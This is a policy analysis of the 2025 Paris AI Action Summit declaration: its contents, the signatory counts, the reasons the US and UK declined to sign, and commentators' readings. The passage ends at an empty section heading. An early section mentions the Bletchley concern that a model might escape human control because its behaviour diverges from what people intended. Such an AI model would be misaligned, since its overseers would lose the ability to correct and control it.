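# Did it matter that the United States and Britain did not sign the 2025 Paris AI declaration?

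## What did the United States and Britain decline to sign?

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France and India chaired together in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It closed with a six-paragraph text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris statement). Fifty-eight states, including China, endorsed it, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, although they had signed the closing texts of the two earlier summits in the series.

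### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Britain started the series on 1 and 2 November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Attendance was capped at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The summit was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry.

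Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from these models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, describes how somebody might misuse a model on purpose, or a model might escape human control because its behaviour does not match what people intended. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, since a capable model might help an attacker break into a network or make a biological weapon, and they wrote of a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration, as did the EU, and New Zealand joined a year later. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write policies in response, which could differ by country.

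Britain also used the occasion to launch the first AI safety institute. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study how to evaluate them, usually without power to regulate the companies that make them. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the institute would give the public sector its own capability for safety testing and research. They also announced a scientific report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) days after the Paris summit.

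South Korea and Britain hosted the next meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders met only by video, with Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, chairing, as Yang (2024) reported in *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration*. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration and an annex on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The United States and Britain signed at both levels, while China signed at neither.

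The Seoul hosts had added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, but most of the concrete results still concerned safety. Governments agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit*, and companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Ministers also agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk in time for the summit in France, but the Paris statement does not mention this work.

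Both countries had changed governments by the time of the Paris summit. Britain had Keir Starmer's Labour government, and in the United States the second Trump administration was three weeks old. "Action" had replaced "safety" in the summit's title. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI, and France used the event to announce more than €109 billion in investment commitments. *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note by the Council of the European Union, lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Only trust in AI and global governance leave much room for discussing frontier risk.

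More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries came to the Paris summit, including several dozen heads of state. CSIS judged that this size made consensus much harder to reach. People could discuss loss of human control at some of the roughly 100 side events, where Bengio was a constant presence. His group had published the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report a week earlier.

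### What the statement contains

The English text of the declaration on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) opens with general principles and then sets out six priorities. The signatories want to widen access to AI to narrow the digital divide between rich and poor countries. They want AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. They favour innovation without market concentration, uses of AI that benefit workers and labour markets, and AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet". The last priority is better coordination of international governance.

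Three projects follow from this list. The most substantial is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which is meant to support shared data, open models, computing power and training for projects that serve the public. Nine countries founded it: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The signatories also welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency to track how much electricity AI consumes, and backed a network of observatories to study how AI affects employment. These observatories gather data, and their findings don't require anyone to change anything.

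The signatories also reaffirmed plans for a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which the UN General Assembly had already adopted in its Global Digital Compact. The remaining lines are mostly acknowledgements of work elsewhere and a list of upcoming conferences.

The Paris statement has one paragraph on safety, three sentences long. In it the governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments that came out of them, and promise to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to information integrity. (In diplomatic prose, "note" means to acknowledge something without endorsing it.) The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement, which doesn't mention frontier models, cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, safety institutes or their tests, or Bengio's report. Semafor's headline, *US, UK refuse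 to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), was therefore misleading. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, which was about AI safety, the Paris statement was about access, work, energy and development, with a paragraph on safety near the end.

The text had also been close to final for some time. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reproduced a draft from 30 January that matches the published version almost word for word. The European Commission sent EU governments what it called the final version on 4 February. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy that circulated in Brussels three days later, differs in substance from the published version in only one sentence, about existing work on AI governance. If American or British negotiators asked for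 larger changes in the last ten days, they did not get them.

### Why it binds nobody

The Paris statement is a political declaration that creates no legal duty for the governments that endorse it. It has no ratification procedure, no deadline for any individual state and no penalty. The same is true of the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

EU officials classed the declaration as a "non-binding instrument", and all the member states approved it by written vote in about two days. Italy said it would decide later whether to join the public interest platform because it did not yet have enough details, a reservation the Council of the European Union printed in *End of written procedure* (2025). A government could therefore endorse the statement and stay out of its main project. An American or British signature, like Italy's, would have had no legal effect.

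### How many signed

News reports put the number of countries that signed at anywhere from 57 to 61, and a few go higher. Part of the confusion came from the Élysée Palace, Macron's office. Its early release of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) listed 58 countries but included Estonia twice, which leaves 57. The Élysée told reporters that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit. The release also listed 15 organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the university Sciences Po, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

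The fuller official list has 60 entries. It lists Estonia once, adds Cambodia, and keeps only two organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission. The other 58 entries are states, counting the Vatican. The Canadian prime minister's website carries this version in English, and the Élysée's French text, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has the same 60 names.

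Most of the published figures come from counting the entries on these lists in different ways. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, gave 58 countries plus the two unions. The Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best'* counted 57 countries and grouped the Vatican with the unions. Both counts are correct. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* wrongly described all 60 signatories as countries. The figure of 61 countries is harder to explain. AL24 News, in *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), attributed it to the Élysée, but none of these official lists has 61 states on it. It may have been a running total from the evening of the summit. The difference matters little, but the documents support a count of 58 states and two regional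 bodies.

### The reasons the two governments gave

The US government gave no official reason for not signing. Reuters noted this on the day in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, and Al Jazeera's *Paris AI summit* still gave no explanation on 12 February. Shortly before the news came out, Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. He attacked two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the privacy regulation known as GDPR, insisted that AI stay free of ideological bias, and warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The speech is an imperfect guide to the refusal because the Paris statement regulates nothing, though journalists reasonably treated it as a guide to American thinking, as Hallam (2025) did in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.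 The reported objections fit the text better, since American officials are said to have disliked its language on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

Britain briefly explained why it did not sign. A government spokesperson said on 11 February that the declaration did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The prime minister's office denied following the American lead and cited the national interest and a balance between opportunity and security. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, added in March that Britain had worked hard on the wording but could not reach agreement on all of it. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes her written answer in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

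None of these statements identifies a passage in the declaration. In the House of Lords on 29 April, Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove, and the minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with the precise details. Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records the exchange. Another peer who raised the matter in July received a letter from Baroness Twycross (2025), a culture minister, that repeated the February wording almost unchanged. The closest to a specific account is an unofficial one from PYMNTS, a business news site, which cited a British government source as saying that Britain had been unable to amend particular language.

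The complaint about national security is at least understandable. British officials seem more likely to have objected because the statement left out the cyber and biological dangers named in their own Bletchley text, though no minister said so publicly. The statement's limit to civil uses of AI is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since the footnote in the Élysée's releases that sets this limit describes it as the practice of previous summits.

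Britain still joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI at the summit and backed a separate statement on cybersecurity, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Clark's answer mentions a further agreement on AI and the workforce. The coalition, which France leads with two UN agencies, aims to reduce AI's environmental impact. It began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and only ten countries, according to France's ecology ministry in *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Britain therefore endorsed sustainability, one of the themes the Americans reportedly objected to, on the same day that it declined to sign a statement with "sustainable" in the title. That makes it hard to believe that the two governments shared a single objection, even if one doubts the denial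 that Britain was following the American lead.

Observers have disagreed ever since about whether the refusal changed how the United States, Britain and their allies deal with the most capable AI models. On what can be called the symbolic view, it changed nothing of substance, because the statement asked for little and barely addressed the risks from those models. On the end-of-consensus view, it ended Western agreement on governing those risks, whatever the merits of the text.

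## What did researchers, civil society and company leaders say the refusal meant?

On the symbolic view, nothing was lost when the United States and Britain refused to sign, because their signatures would have changed nothing. The Paris statement created no duties, and its one paragraph on safety praised the earlier summits without adding to them. Had the two countries signed, no company would have had to test a model that it was not already testing, and no safety institute would have gained staff or access to models. The institutes and the companies were already doing the work that bears on frontier risk, and that work did not depend on who signed in Paris.

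Someone who holds the end-of-consensus view can accept all of this and reply that the Bletchley Declaration created no duties either, but mattered because of who signed it. In the British defence think tank RUSI's commentary *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that the United States and Britain host most of the leading companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. An agreement without the two countries would leave out most of the models it is supposed to cover. The weakness of the Paris statement adds to the concern, because governments that would not sign something this mild seem unlikely to sign something demanding. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* comes close to this argument, calling it a diplomatic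 failure that neither country signed even a watered-down text.

### What "consensus" could mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "consensus", which could mean at least three things. It could mean agreement that frontier risks are serious, which governments expressed at Bletchley Park and can keep believing without acting on it. It could also mean agreement to test models together, which is more practical and involves far fewer countries. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025) recounts that by late 2024 the American and British institutes had jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, under voluntary arrangements with the companies. Or it could mean agreement on international rules, such as common limits on what developers may release.

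Western governments had already agreed on some international AI rules. In September 2024 the United States, Britain and the EU signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which is legally binding on the states that ratify it. But they had not agreed on common limits for developers of frontier models. The EU had passed its AI Act, and the United States had no comparable law. The refusal in Paris might make an agreement on common limits less likely, but it did not end an existing one.

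Some press coverage presented the refusal as damaging AI regulation, although the statement regulates nothing. Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* opened by saying that the international consensus on regulating the safe use of AI looked "shattered". The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, said the statement supported AI regulation and that a global regulatory umbrella had suffered a setback. The Guardian report reprinted by the Irish Examiner was more careful, describing a blow to hopes for a concerted approach.

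ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Andrew Bolster of Black Duck, a software security company, saw a growing "Atlantic AI rift" and called it a wake-up call for firms that operate AI products in several countries. He was thinking of rules in domestic law, such as the GDPR and California's privacy acts. Firms have to follow these laws whoever signs a declaration, so the rift he described would have existed even without the refusal.

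### A text too weak to sign

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called on countries not to sign because it found the statement extremely vague and unambitious, according to CSIS. The institute wanted governments to agree that frontier risks are serious, and it evidently saw no value in signatures on a text that left those risks out.

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who founded and leads the institute, also said in a statement quoted by Davies in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that the weakness of the text "led countries not to sign". That explanation fits Britain, whose spokesperson complained of too little clarity and too little on national security. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2025) also found the British reason the more sensible of the two. But Tegmark's explanation fits the United States badly. American officials reportedly disliked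 the language on inclusivity and the environment, and Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. A text with more about loss of control would probably have pushed the Americans further away.

A Times report cited by Ó hÉigeartaigh makes Tegmark's explanation even harder to apply to the United States. The newspaper reported that the Americans had demanded that the statement not mention existential risk (here, the danger that AI could destroy humanity), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. These demands appear to have had little effect. The leaked draft of 30 January, ten days into the new administration, already contained nothing on existential risk, and the published text still referred to the UN and sustainability. The French organisers had their own reasons for leaving out existential risk. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who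 led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, called the statement actively harmful and said that Britain was right not to sign it, and for the right reason. Mowshowitz thought the Americans had refused for the wrong reason, because they had asked for the omissions that made the text so bad. Mowshowitz also thought that hopes for international coordination on existential risk were "utterly collapsing", but blamed this on the priorities of the French hosts and the Trump administration. On that account, the missing signatures did not cause the collapse and were at most a result of it.

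Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI, was also glad that neither country signed. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he blamed the text for splitting governments that had been united at Bletchley Park, and noted that Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had signed there but not in Paris. Counting the United States and Britain, six of the 28 Bletchley countries did not sign in Paris, while the other 22, including China, did. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that several Bletchley countries besides the United States and Britain had refused. But a country's absence from the list of signatories is weaker evidence than a public refusal, and neither writer explains any of the additional absences.

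Before the summit began, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's safety institute, told Transformer that signing would not serve the new US administration, because the leaked draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems. If the Americans stayed out, he said, Britain should "strongly consider" staying out as well. The weakness of the text does not explain why Britain's choice should depend on America's, since the text would have been just as weak with an American signature. The advice makes more sense if Britain's working relationship with the United States mattered more than signing the declaration, as it probably did for somebody who cares about joint testing.

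Connor Axiotes, another commentator in this camp, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was unsure how happy to be about the refusal, since neither government seemed to be taking a stand for safety. His worry is reasonable, because a government that rejects a weak text in the hope of a stronger one may return to negotiate, while one that dislikes the whole enterprise probably won't.

### The case that the refusal did damage

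The most widely reported criticism of Britain came from Full Fact, a fact-checking charity. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and ethical AI. The BBC, the Guardian and Computer Weekly all carried the criticism.

Dudfield's subject, however, was misinformation. The press release calls for bolder government action against false AI-generated material that can damage public health and democracy, and does not mention frontier models, joint testing or international rules for developers. The Paris statement has only half a sentence on misinformation, and signing it would not have committed Britain to any of the action Dudfield wanted. The refusal may have hurt Britain's reputation, but that would not show that Western agreement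 on frontier risk had ended.

Other critics doubted Britain's motives. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches AI and society, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, a non-profit, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the American refusal was unsurprising, but she couldn't tell whether Britain objected to a particular passage or was trying to stay on good terms with Trump and American investors. Ministers never named a passage, so the doubt was justified.

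In *The Paris Summit* (2025), Giulia Torchio and Francesco Tasin of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, describe international alignment on AI as "cracking under the pressures of Trumpian politics" and take the two refusals as a sign of a crisis of multilateralism. They mainly mean coordination on regulation and safety, which is closest to agreement on international rules. They write that it is "yet to be seen" whether the shift will end international AI governance, and they still regard the summit series as the best hope for coordination.

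Most of Torchio and Tasin's evidence for the cracking concerns the United States. They cite Britain as a second country that snubbed the summit, although the British government gave different reasons and signed other agreements in Paris the same day. Without Britain, their evidence shows that a new US administration left a position its allies still held. That could be just as serious in practice, because the major AI companies are in the United States. But other Western governments could still agree among themselves and carry on without it.

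### Institutions, money and the Bletchley legacy

Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, thought the argument over signatures distracted from the summit's results. He had attended many government events that ended in statements and handshakes, and told Computer Weekly that the ones that matter produce "institutions, money, change and delivery". By that test, the important results were the sustainability coalition, French and European funding, open-source tools, data-sharing agreements for public bodies, and Current AI, a new foundation for AI in the public interest. Wildeford put Current AI's initial funding at $400 million.

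This is good support for the symbolic view of declarations in general, but none of Bracken's examples concerns frontier risk. Current AI may well have mattered more than the Paris statement, but its success would not show whether governments were still testing dangerous models together. Applying Bracken's test to frontier risk would require looking at the safety institutes' budgets, staff and access.

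The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From The AI Action Summit* also played down the American refusal, but for a different reason. Its main takeaway was that Europe and much of the rest of the world had formed a new bloc around open-source AI. The statement offers little support for this. It mentions open models once, and only "in compliance with countries frameworks", and agreeing on such a general phrase does not yet make some 58 countries a bloc.

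Companies had meanwhile carried on with the promises they made in Seoul. Wildeford welcomed new safety frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and noted that Mistral, the French developer that Macron had promoted all week, had promised one but not produced it. CSIS observed that none of the firms presented their frameworks at the summit, where they preferred to show new products. The companies had prepared the frameworks before anyone refused to sign, so the frameworks are not evidence of what happened afterwards, though a supporter of the symbolic view can point out that this work continued without any contribution from the Paris statement.

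Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet gave Britain's refusal its most favourable reading. Their RUSI article, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, said that the government's stated reasons, taken together with its continued spending on the safety institute and on research through ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious science, could show a willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy and to turn Britain's expertise in safety into a competitive advantage. They were concerned with both agreement that the risks are serious and the technical work that follows from it.

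The reading is plausible because it rests on what Britain did as well as what it said, but it remains an interpretation that ministers didn't adopt. In her July letter, Baroness Twycross explained the decision without mentioning Bletchley. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who shares many of Campos and Touzet's concerns, read the decision in the opposite way. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he joked that Britain had fallen back on its one coherent policy of not annoying the Americans. The refusal alone can't show which reading is right, because Britain would have declined to sign whether it was defending Bletchley or following Washington.

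### Critics who welcomed the turn away from safety

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, considers the refusal a missed opportunity. In his view, Paris was a chance to push existential risk to the margins permanently, and the United States and Britain could have secured that change by signing. He regards loss of control as a far-fetched danger that draws attention away from real ones, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

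MacCarthy regretted the refusal for almost the opposite reason to most of its critics, wanting governments to stop agreeing about one frontier risk, loss of control, but to keep testing models for other frontier risks. This position shows why it helps to distinguish between the meanings of consensus, since a government can give up on a shared account of the risks and still let its experts examine models with an ally.

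However, the statement does not support the claim about cementing. MacCarthy quotes its line about making innovation thrive as evidence of the new priorities, but the statement also commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety. By signing, the two governments would have praised the process that MacCarthy wanted to end. The statement does not mention loss of control, which suits MacCarthy's purpose, but it would have omitted the subject even if 60 states had signed instead of 58.

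In *The Paris AI Summit*, written for Oxford's AI ethics institute, John Tasioulas, Ignacio Cofone and Caroline Green also welcomed the attention to human rights, work and sustainability, and the move away from what they called "AI safety" rhetoric. But they thought the refusal was perhaps more significant than the declaration, and concluded that the summit had shown there was no unified democratic consensus on AI regulation.

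Their wording is more exact than most because they referred to international rules and described them as absent, not as ending. They also noticed how much Vance and the statement had in common. Vance promised a "pro-worker" path for AI and warned about powerful incumbents, while the signatories wanted AI to benefit workers and innovation to thrive without market concentration. On these subjects, at least, the Americans were not rejecting the statement's aims.

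Tasioulas and colleagues also suggested how an American refusal to cooperate might do harm beyond the United States, which few others did at the time. They described a "Trump factor", in which the United States stays out of joint efforts and threatens tariffs, and the EU responds by moving towards lighter regulation. Their example was the AI Liability Directive, a proposed EU law on compensation for harm caused by AI, which the EU had just abandoned. But they were writing on 13 February, two days after the refusal, and the EU could hardly have dropped the proposal in response so quickly. American pressure over a longer period is a more likely influence.

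### What company leaders said, and which companies signed

Journalists often reported company leaders' complaints alongside the news of the refusal, which made the two easy to confuse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to concentrate on the risks of AI, the economic changes it would bring and the need for democracies to keep the lead. His statement, which Davies and Mowshowitz both quote at length, contains no criticism of the United States or Britain for not signing. Its call for democracies to keep the lead is close to what Vance had argued.

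Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was warmer. He spoke of "really useful discussions" and the need to embrace opportunities while mitigating risks. Mowshowitz took this as a very polite way of saying that the house was on fire. He may be right, but Hassabis did not mention the refusal either.

The Ada Lovelace Institute commented mostly on the declaration's text. UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* (2025) reported that on 10 February, the day before the British government confirmed its decision, the institute called the declaration "not strong enough" and complained that it contained no tools to hold technology companies accountable. But its director, Gaia Marcus, also criticised the refusal, saying in one version of a Guardian report that Britain's actions went against the global governance that AI needs. These positions are consistent,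 since one can think a text inadequate and still want one's government to sign it as a minimum on which to build. The Future of Life Institute also thought the text inadequate but drew the opposite conclusion about signing.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell's phrase "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude" referred to the declaration's failure to address catastrophic risks, as Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* makes clear. He should not count as a critic of the refusal, and neither should Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, who attacked the leaked draft before either government had announced anything.

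UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed Britain's refusal to sign. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that the industry's growing need for energy was hard to balance with environmental responsibility, and he hoped that Britain would keep its opportunities to work closely with American partners. He did not cite safety, which suggests that supporters of the decision may not all have shared the government's stated reasons.

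The list of signatories reveals little about what the industry thought. Hugging Face was the only company on the first list that the AI Action Summit released. That list also included the Partnership on AI (a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together), a Latin American internet association and the European consumer organisation BEUC. No developer of leading models appears, not even Mistral. These developers had made their own promises in Seoul, so their absence from the Paris list does not necessarily mean that they objected.

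The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, did sign the declaration. ITPro reported that its chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, responded to Vance's speech by insisting on safeguards where AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public service. This was again a serious concern, but it was not about frontier risk.

### Predictions that later events could test

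Several commentators also made predictions, which are a fairer test of their views than their mood in February 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh's were the most specific. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that hope of consensus in Paris had "evaporated", but did not conclude that cooperation was over. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that any cooperation would need American support, which should be easier to win for a narrow agenda on the security of the most advanced models than for a broad one that included diversity, inclusion and present-day harms. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore thought that trying to put all of these back into the next summit, in India, would be a mistake and would at best produce watered-down results.

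Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought that a major international security incident involving a powerful model might revive interest in cooperation, even between rivals. The reasoning is that China, the United States and Britain all have far more computer systems to protect than any criminal group does, and none of them wants such a group to take over a powerful model and use it to commit large-scale fraud or disrupt power and water supplies. They might begin by sharing ways to keep models secure, while still competing in everything else. Meanwhile, the American and British institutes would keep testing models together and could later bring in allies through the institute network. If the two institutes had stopped working together after Paris, that would have strongly supported the view that consensus had ended on joint testing, whatever happened to the declarations.

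Mowshowitz also expected governments to act only after a crisis, but was more pessimistic about the result. He thought their reaction would probably be unwise and badly informed because they would not have built up expertise or international ties beforehand. Governments could therefore start talking again after an incident without it being clear which of the two was right about the quality of their response.

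Wildeford predicted that the consensus of 2026 would be quite different from that of 2025, just as it had changed each year since 2022. Wildeford compared this to Covid, when people first dismissed the threat, then expected society to change for ever, and were wrong both times. The forecast is a little too safe, since almost any change of mood would fit it, but it contradicts a belief that Wildeford saw spreading after Paris, that concern about AI safety was obsolete and might never return. Wildeford also expected India, by default, to repeat the French approach.

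Campos and Touzet saw potential for a British and European "AI risk management bloc". They also proposed splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for the technology's public benefits, and creating a new forum for risk management if that failed. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies. MacCarthy said the next thing to watch was whether the US AI Safety Institute would survive under the Trump administration.

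Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said during the week of the summit that Britain would regulate AI and require companies to hand over their models to its institute for testing, according to a post by the journalist Shakeel Hashim that Mowshowitz quotes. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied by taking back "every mean thing" he had said about the UK. Such a law would have been strong evidence for Campos and Touzet's reading of the refusal, and much harder than the refusal to explain as a favour to Washington.

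## Could two more signatures have preserved agreement on frontier risk?

Signatures from the United States and Britain could have preserved agreement on frontier risk only if the Paris statement contained some such agreement, or if signing would have helped to bring it about later. The statement contained very little. Whether signing would have helped later is harder to judge, because non-binding declarations sometimes change what governments do. But signing was unlikely to help in the usual ways, because the organisers had left frontier risk out of the draft at least twelve days before the two governments refused to sign.

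### How a signature can matter without legal force

The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that governments often prefer informal agreements to treaties because they can reach them quickly, avoid ratification at home, change the terms later and avoid making a conspicuous pledge. But a government loses little by abandoning a less public pledge, so its partners have less reason to rely on it. The Bletchley Declaration was informal, so no parliament had to approve it. That made it easier for 28 countries to agree, but it also meant that a new American president could disregard it without repealing anything.

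Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), judged agreements by how strongly they oblige the parties, how precise they are and how much authority they delegate to an outside body. Soft law is weak in at least one of these respects, and an agreement weak in all three is closer to ordinary politics than to law. Most of the Paris statement is weak in all three. The Seoul ministers made no legally binding commitment either, but they were more precise, naming a task and a date. In Paris the signatories promised to "keep addressing" AI's risks to information integrity, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that a government had broken that promise.

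The legal scholars Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer count non-binding promises as soft law when they create expectations about future conduct. In *International Soft Law* (2010), they explain that such promises can be enough when governments mainly need to coordinate. If the American and British institutes want to compare their results, both benefit from running the same test, and neither has much reason to depart from it once they have written it down. Restraint is harder, because if two countries agree to hold back dangerous models, each may gain by letting its own companies release first, and a non-binding promise does little to stop that. A non-binding signature is therefore likely to be more useful for joint testing than for common limits on developers.

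This literature suggests several effects that two more signatures might have had at Paris, each of which would have left evidence. A signature can signal what a government intends. If the refusals sent such a signal, other governments or companies would have changed their plans after 11 February and given the refusal as a reason. But anyone who had heard Vance's speech learned little more about American intentions from the missing signature. In a Financial Times report reproduced in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute called the speech a "180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration.

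Britain's refusal was more informative, because Britain had founded the summits and its spokesman said it agreed with much of the declaration. Matt Warman, a former digital minister speaking for the trade body UKAI, thought the failure to agree on wording probably signaled further disagreements. He was quoted in a Times report reproduced in Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*.

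Signatures can also entrench wording, since negotiators like to reuse phrases that governments have already accepted. American and British ministers accepted the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Paris priorities include the same words, but not the Seoul language about severe risks. Two more signatures in Paris would have strengthened wording on access, energy and jobs for later negotiators to copy, but provided none on biological weapons or loss of control.

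Leaders can use a declaration to give an organisation a mandate, as they did in Seoul when they agreed to set up the institute network. The organisation's founding documents then cite the declaration, and budgets and staff follow. The Paris signatories gave no organisation a job concerning frontier risk, so the United States and Britain had no such mandate to strengthen by signing.

When prominent countries sign a declaration, it can be awkward for other governments to stay out, and when they refuse, it can be easier for others to refuse too. Evidence of the second effect would be countries that withdrew afterwards or cited the American refusal to explain their absence. Between the Élysée's first list and the official one, Cambodia joined and no state left. The 27 EU members, nearly half of the 58 states that signed, were also fairly unlikely to be swayed, since according to the Council of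 the European Union they had voted for the EU's own endorsement by the evening of 6 February.

Reputation constrains a government or company when people hold it to its word. A public tracker grades AI companies on their Seoul commitments, although Mowshowitz complained that its grades were too close together and far too kind to Meta. The evidence of such pressure is that someone accuses a signatory of breaking a promise, and perhaps that the signatory changes its behaviour in response. Signing in Paris would not have committed the United States and Britain to any new promise on frontier risk that they could be accused of breaking. They had made their existing promises at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and declining to sign the Paris declaration did not cancel them.

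### What had already changed

The summit had moved away from frontier risk before it opened, with a new name, a wider agenda and many more participants. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary, governments originally wanted the summit series to strengthen the science of frontier risk, which was the purpose of the International AI Safety Report. They also wanted companies to present and improve their safety frameworks, and hoped to build towards cooperation between rival powers.

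By his account, the organisers put discussion of the report in a back room, while people who wanted to present company frameworks or new security threats hastily arranged meetings in hotels around Paris. Ó hÉigeartaigh also found the discussion of present-day harms muted, so attention had not simply shifted from frontier risk to bias or misinformation. All of this would have happened even if the United States and Britain had signed.

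DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reported that the Trump administration had rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI and announced one meant to "enhance America's leadership". Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Its repeal removed a legal means of learning about dangerous models in the country that produces most of them. The administration repealed the order on its own, three weeks before it declined to sign the declaration, and the repeal changed policy on frontier risk much more than the refusal to sign, since the declaration hardly mentioned that risk.

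The drafting history supports the same conclusion. According to Worldcrunch, diplomats usually negotiate a summit declaration for weeks and bracket the few passages still in dispute for leaders to settle. The 30 January draft that Transformer published has no brackets, and its only blank is the number of participating countries. The leaked draft may have been a clean copy with the brackets removed, but it reads like a text that the hosts considered finished.

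The AI Action Summit text of 7 February differed from the leaked draft in only one sentence, about a "mapping" of existing AI governance, and the published statement restored the draft's wording. If anyone reopened the question of frontier risk in those days, it did not change the text.

### What became of the promises made in Seoul

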